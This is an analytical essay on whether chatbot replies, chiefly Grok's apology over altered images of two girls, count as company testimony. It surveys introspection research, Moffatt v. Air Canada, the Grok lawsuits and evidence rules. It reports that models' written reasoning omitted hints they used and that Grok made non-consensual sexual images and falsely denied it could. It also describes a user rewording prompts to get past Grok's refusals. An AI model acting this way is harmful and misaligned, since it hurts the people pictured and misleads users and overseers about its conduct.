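*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) starts from the problem that conversation alone cannot distinguish real introspection from confabulation, a plausible account made up without access to the facts. As a model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations, and particular patterns in them correspond to particular concepts. Lindsey therefore added the pattern for a known concept to a model's activations and examined what the model reported about its own state. In some scenarios, the models detected an injected concept and named it correctly. Some could also use a record of their earlier intentions to distinguish their own output from words the experimenter had inserted. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4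 and 4.1 generally did best, though results varied across models in complex ways.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that such tests show introspection. In one of the two designs they re-examined, models had to predict labels derived from their own hidden states. Simple classifiers that saw only the input text did equally well, so the task did not require access to those states. In the other, models had to detect tampering with their internal states, but could not reliably distinguish it from odd changes to the input. This suggests that they detected something unusual without identifying where it was.

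A later experiment partly answers this objection. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) altered a model's hidden states while keeping the visible text the same, and found evidence that the alterations caused the differences in its reports. The study uses Lindsey's strict definition of introspection, which requires a report to be accurate, to depend causally on the state it describes, and to arise from an internal representation of that state. A model that infers from its earlier output that something went wrong does not qualify. By this standard, Grok's reference to "a failure in safeguards" was not introspection even if it was correct, because Grok could have inferred the failure from the picture.

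Tests closer to everyday questions have also had mixed results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes a model that researchers trained to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The results suggested that the model had information an outside observer of that behaviour would lack. But when other researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical, each model's answers matched its own internal probabilities no better than other models' answers did. In further experiments, models used hints that researchers had planted in questions, but their written reasoning mentioned the hints in only a minority of cases. The overview cites experiments from the 1970s that found the same weakness in people, with participants confidently giving reasons that had not caused their choices.

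Even the favourable results on introspection would not support Grok's claims about xAI, because they concern a model's internal activations while it handles a particular text. Those activations do not normally carry over from one user's request to another's, so a model with excellent introspection would have had no access on 31 December to the computation that produced an image on 28 December. Introspection could not have revealed a decision by xAI's staff either, because that is not a state of the model. News of a review could have reached Grok only as text, through its training data, a search or instructions from xAI. If xAI's instructions had mentioned one, a reporter would have needed to see them, or to hear from the company, before treating Grok's sentence as news of a review.

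## Who answers for what a company's chatbot says?

Critics of the January headlines held that Grok's apology was not an apology from xAI, and also that xAI is responsible for what Grok says. These claims seem to conflict, because if a company is responsible for whatever its chatbot says, the chatbot's apology would appear to be the company's too.

A company can be liable for harm its chatbot does without the chatbot's words being the company's testimony. A carmaker may be liable for a speedometer that reads too low, but nobody would quote the dial as the carmaker's explanation of the fault. Whether a sentence counts as a company's testimony depends on whether somebody at the company knew the facts and chose to state them. xAI could owe damages over the image of the two girls even if nobody there ever read the apology.

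### The airline's chatbot

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that passengers could claim the reduction after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page that gave the opposite rule. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

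In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

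The decision stops a company from disowning its chatbot as a separate party, but it applies only in small part to the Grok case. Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss. Moffatt was a paying customer who bought tickets because of the chatbot's answer. The two girls did not rely on anything Grok wrote, and their injury came from a picture. A newspaper reader who believed the apology would struggle to show a duty or a loss. X also warns users to verify Grok's answers, whereas Air Canada never produced the contract terms it wanted to rely on. A Canadian small-claims decision also does not bind an American court.

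Moffatt's case also shows that a company can be liable for its chatbot's statements even when they are not treated as evidence. Air Canada lost because the chatbot's answer about its fare policy was wrong, and Rivers did not use that answer as evidence of the policy. The admission in the case came from an employee, who wrote to Moffatt in February 2023 that the chatbot had provided "misleading words".

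One of the Grok lawsuits resembles Moffatt's complaint more closely, because it alleges that a chatbot told a user what the service would do and the service then did otherwise. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI on 15 January over sexualised images of her, according to her lawyers, C.A. Goldberg. TheWrap's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Ex Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok-Generated Sexual Images* reports her claim that Grok assured her that her images would "not be used or altered without explicit consent", and that users went on making explicit pictures of her. To win on Moffatt's theory, she would need to show that she acted on the assurance and suffered a loss as a result. Her lawyers argue mainly that Grok is a dangerous product and a public nuisance.

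### Users, makers and the "neutral tool"

In January, X and Musk took the position that the person who prompts Grok for an illegal image is responsible for it. Six months later, xAI took that position to court. In *Elon Musk's xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*, Maruf reported for CNN that xAI sued Terry Wayne Harwood on 14 July for breaking its terms of service, accusing him of using Grok to turn non-sexual photographs into sexually explicit images.

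The complaint opens with a screenshot of Musk's January warning, according to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok*. In the complaint, xAI calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control" and accuses Harwood of writing misleading prompts. The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* quotes a further passage, in which xAI says Grok refused his requests and he kept altering them to get around its moderation. The company also says it has suspended more than 52,000 accounts and sent more than 73,000 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and that these led to nearly 250 arrests in 2026.

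A user who sets out to make such images deserves much of the blame, and Techdirt warned in January that people were overlooking the legal risk to X's users. But xAI decides which requests Grok refuses, so "neutral tool" is a poor description of it. The account of Harwood's persistence also doesn't fit the December image well. As far as anyone has reported, that user just asked Grok to change the girls' clothes, and it did.

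The people suing xAI blame Grok's design. In *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp* (2026), a class action from January, a South Carolina woman says she posted a photograph of herself, fully clothed, and found the next day that Grok had published a version showing her in a revealing bikini. X at first refused to take it down, then removed it on the third day. Her lawyers argue that Grok was defective because it had no safeguard requiring the consent of the person pictured, both made and published the images, and could not delete its own posts when a victim asked. They list precautions they call standard in the industry, such as screening prompts and automatically checking each finished picture before anyone sees it. They also quote xAI's published instructions for Grok, which set "no restrictions on adult sexual content" unless other instructions imposed some. A separate instruction told Grok to avoid child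 sexual abuse material.

The user can be at fault for the request and the company for the design, so blaming the user does not clear the company. The legal dispute is over Section 230, the American law that shields online services from liability for content that other people provide. In *Grok, 'Censorship,' & the Collapse of Accountability*, DiResta and Szóka (2026) argue that the shield does not cover content a company helps to develop, including the images Grok generates. St. Clair's lawyers make the same argument in their complaint, quoted by The Verge, where they write that material Grok generates and publishes "is xAI's own creation".

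If a court accepts that phrase, the apology is xAI's own creation too. xAI might then have to answer for the text if, for example, it had defamed somebody. But such a ruling would not show that anyone at xAI knew the image was "a failure in safeguards", or that a review was under way.

St. Clair's case had not reached that point by the summer. *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (Mealey's, 2026) reported in July that a New York judge had refused to pause its transfer to a federal court in Texas. That month, new plaintiffs also joined a class action over sexual images of children. The suit names SpaceXAI and another AI company, Stability AI, according to Michigan Public (2026).

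### Did the headlines protect xAI?

Molloy, in *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, called the "Grok apologizes" framing "a gift to tech companies", because the chatbot takes the blame while Musk and his executives "face no scrutiny whatsoever". Lorenz argued that the framing made it seem that some entity had taken responsibility when nobody had. This effect is plausible, since a reader who believes that repairs are under way has less reason to ask why the company won't answer questions.

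Governments still questioned the company, so Molloy's "no scrutiny whatsoever" was too strong. French authorities flagged the images as illegal on 2 January, the same day Reuters published its first headline. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted the company on 5 January and later opened a formal investigation. California's attorney general opened one on 14 January. DiResta and Szóka add that Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok and that three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps from their stores. In their view, foreign regulators and sustained public outrage forced whatever change Musk made.

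None of these officials is known to have relied on Grok's replies. The nearest case is Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, who called the images unlawful and asked for guardrails. DiResta and Szóka criticise him for asserting that X was taking the problem seriously. But Cruz posted on 7 January, four days after X's safety account promised to act against illegal content, so he could have based his assertion on a statement from the company itself.

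The headlines may still have reassured ordinary readers, though no known study has measured this. They could also have had the opposite effect, because "X Admits" makes a company look guilty, and few corporate lawyers would have let an executive sign a note volunteering that the company's product had potentially broken the law on child abuse images.

### Grok's replies as evidence

American courts generally exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true. Federal Rule of Evidence 801 exempts an opposing party's statements, which lawyers commonly call admissions. The exemption covers the party's own statements, statements it has adopted as true, those made by a person it authorised to speak on the subject, and those made by an employee or agent about a matter within the scope of the job. An apology signed by an xAI executive would easily qualify.

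Grok's apology fits none of these categories well. The rule defines a statement as something a person asserts, and Grok is not a person or an employee. A plaintiff who argued that xAI had authorised or adopted the apology would also have to explain the defiant "big deal" reply.

The exception also covers xAI's statements only when they are offered against xAI. If Grok's posts counted as xAI's statements, a plaintiff could use the exception to present the confession, but xAI could not use it to present Grok's denials.

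The South Carolina woman's experience shows why treating Grok's statements as xAI's would be a bad way to establish facts. She complained to Grok about the picture. According to *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp*, Grok denied making it, denied having posted any images since 1 January, and claimed that it could not generate or edit images. In the same exchange it apologised for what was happening to her and called it "invasive". Anyone who treats the apology as evidence of what xAI knew needs a reason not to treat the denials the same way. Her lawyers did not treat the apology as an admission by xAI. They wrote that the company's response to the scandal was "not to admit that it had made a mistake".

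In *Jane Doe 1 v. X.AI Corp*, filed in March 2026, lawyers for three teenagers from Tennessee allege that a man used an app built on xAI's technology to make sexual images and videos of girls he knew. To show what Grok had been doing on X, they write that its account "has posted acknowledgement" of the altered picture of 28 December, and that further posts acknowledged several more. They use almost the same wording for a company post of July 2025, so a judge could not tell from the complaint that a person wrote the July post and a chatbot generated the others.

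The first of the two posts the lawyers cite may not be the apology. The description matches it, down to the girls' ages, but the lawyers date the post to 30 December, a day before the apology, and the time encoded in the post's ID number gives the same date. This suggests that the post is one of Grok's earlier answers in the thread. The second post dates from 1 January and fits the reply about "isolated cases".

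A complaint only sets out what the plaintiffs hope to prove, so they risk little by quoting Grok at this stage, but the quotes may not help them much later. The federal laws on child abuse images that they invoke require the company to have acted knowingly, and a generated reply does not show that anyone at xAI knew anything. Jane Doe 1 also learned of the images of her on 6 December, so posts from the end of that month cannot show what xAI knew when somebody made the images.

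The same complaint contains better evidence, written by people at xAI. The lawyers quote instructions that xAI published in November 2025, in which it told Grok to assume good intent and said that "teenage" or "girl" "does not necessarily imply underage". They also reproduce a reply that Parsa Tajik, a member of xAI's technical staff, posted on 1 January to a user who had raised the problem of altered photographs of children. One employee's reply on X is not a company statement, but Rule 801 could cover it if the subject fell within Tajik's job. Tajik's reply cannot have been Grok's source for "xAI is reviewing", because its post number places it about nineteen hours after the post that is probably the apology.

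### "Gemini confirmed"

Publishers suing Google have relied more heavily on a chatbot's account of itself. In early 2026, Hachette and Cengage were trying to join a California copyright case over the books Google used to train its Gemini models. Their lawyers got Gemini to produce details and quotations from N.K. Jemisin's novel *The Fifth Season*. They quoted its answer that these came "directly from my internal training data" and wrote that Gemini had "confirmed" the source.

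Ball compared this with the Grok headlines. Unlike a person, who knows whether they have read a book, a model cannot look up its training data after training. According to Ball, Gemini is no more reliable on whether a book was in its own training data than on whether it was in ChatGPT's. This goes slightly too far, since a model's ability to recite long passages is some evidence that it trained on them. But anyone who reads the recited passages has the same evidence, so Gemini's "yes" adds nothing to it.

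Jay Edelson, whose firm represents the publishers, more or less accepted this. He told Ball that the lawyers were confident because of "the word-for-word reproduction of passages". If Google wanted to argue that Gemini's remarks about those passages had no legal significance, he said, "we look forward to that argument". Ball suspects this is a tactic, because to argue that Gemini cannot know its training data, Google might have to explain how the model works. That could open its records to discovery, when each side must hand over evidence.

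Google (2026) told the California court that the publishers had brought a new class action in New York in July. *Hachette Book Group, Inc. v. Google LLC* (2026) repeats Gemini's answer and adds an excerpt from its "Thinking" mode, which displays text presented as the model's reasoning. The excerpt includes the sentence "I've verified my knowledge is based on the book's text". Yet a few pages earlier, the lawyers write that all such models can do is "produce text that appears coherent and responsive to user queries", which would include Gemini's confirmation.

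They have stronger material in the same document. They print a section of N. Gregory Mankiw's textbook *Principles of Economics* beside nearly identical output from Gemini. They also quote internal Google documents. According to one, the company's AI teams "chose to use copyrighted books" because leaving them out hurt Gemini's performance. A court can compare the two texts without believing Gemini's output about itself, and the internal documents are the kind of employee statement that Rule 801 was written to cover.

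### Rules for machine output

If a chatbot's output is treated as the work of a machine, it is not hearsay, but the side offering it as evidence must still show that the machine works reliably. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a marker with coordinates, which Google Earth had automatically placed on an image, was not hearsay because a program had made it and no person had asserted anything.

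In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a draft Rule 707 for public comment. The rule would cover machine output that would count as expert evidence if a human witness gave it. If a party offered such output without an expert, the judge would apply the test for expert testimony, which requires sufficient data, reliable methods, and a reliable application of those methods to the case. Grok's apology would do badly on such a test if offered as evidence of what went wrong at xAI, because Grok produced the opposite account when another user asked for one.

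A plaintiff could still use Grok's posts as evidence of what Grok posted, whether or not the posts were true. When the South Carolina woman used X's own interface to complain, Grok answered that it had no image tools. That answer helps her both because it was false and because it was the response to her complaint.
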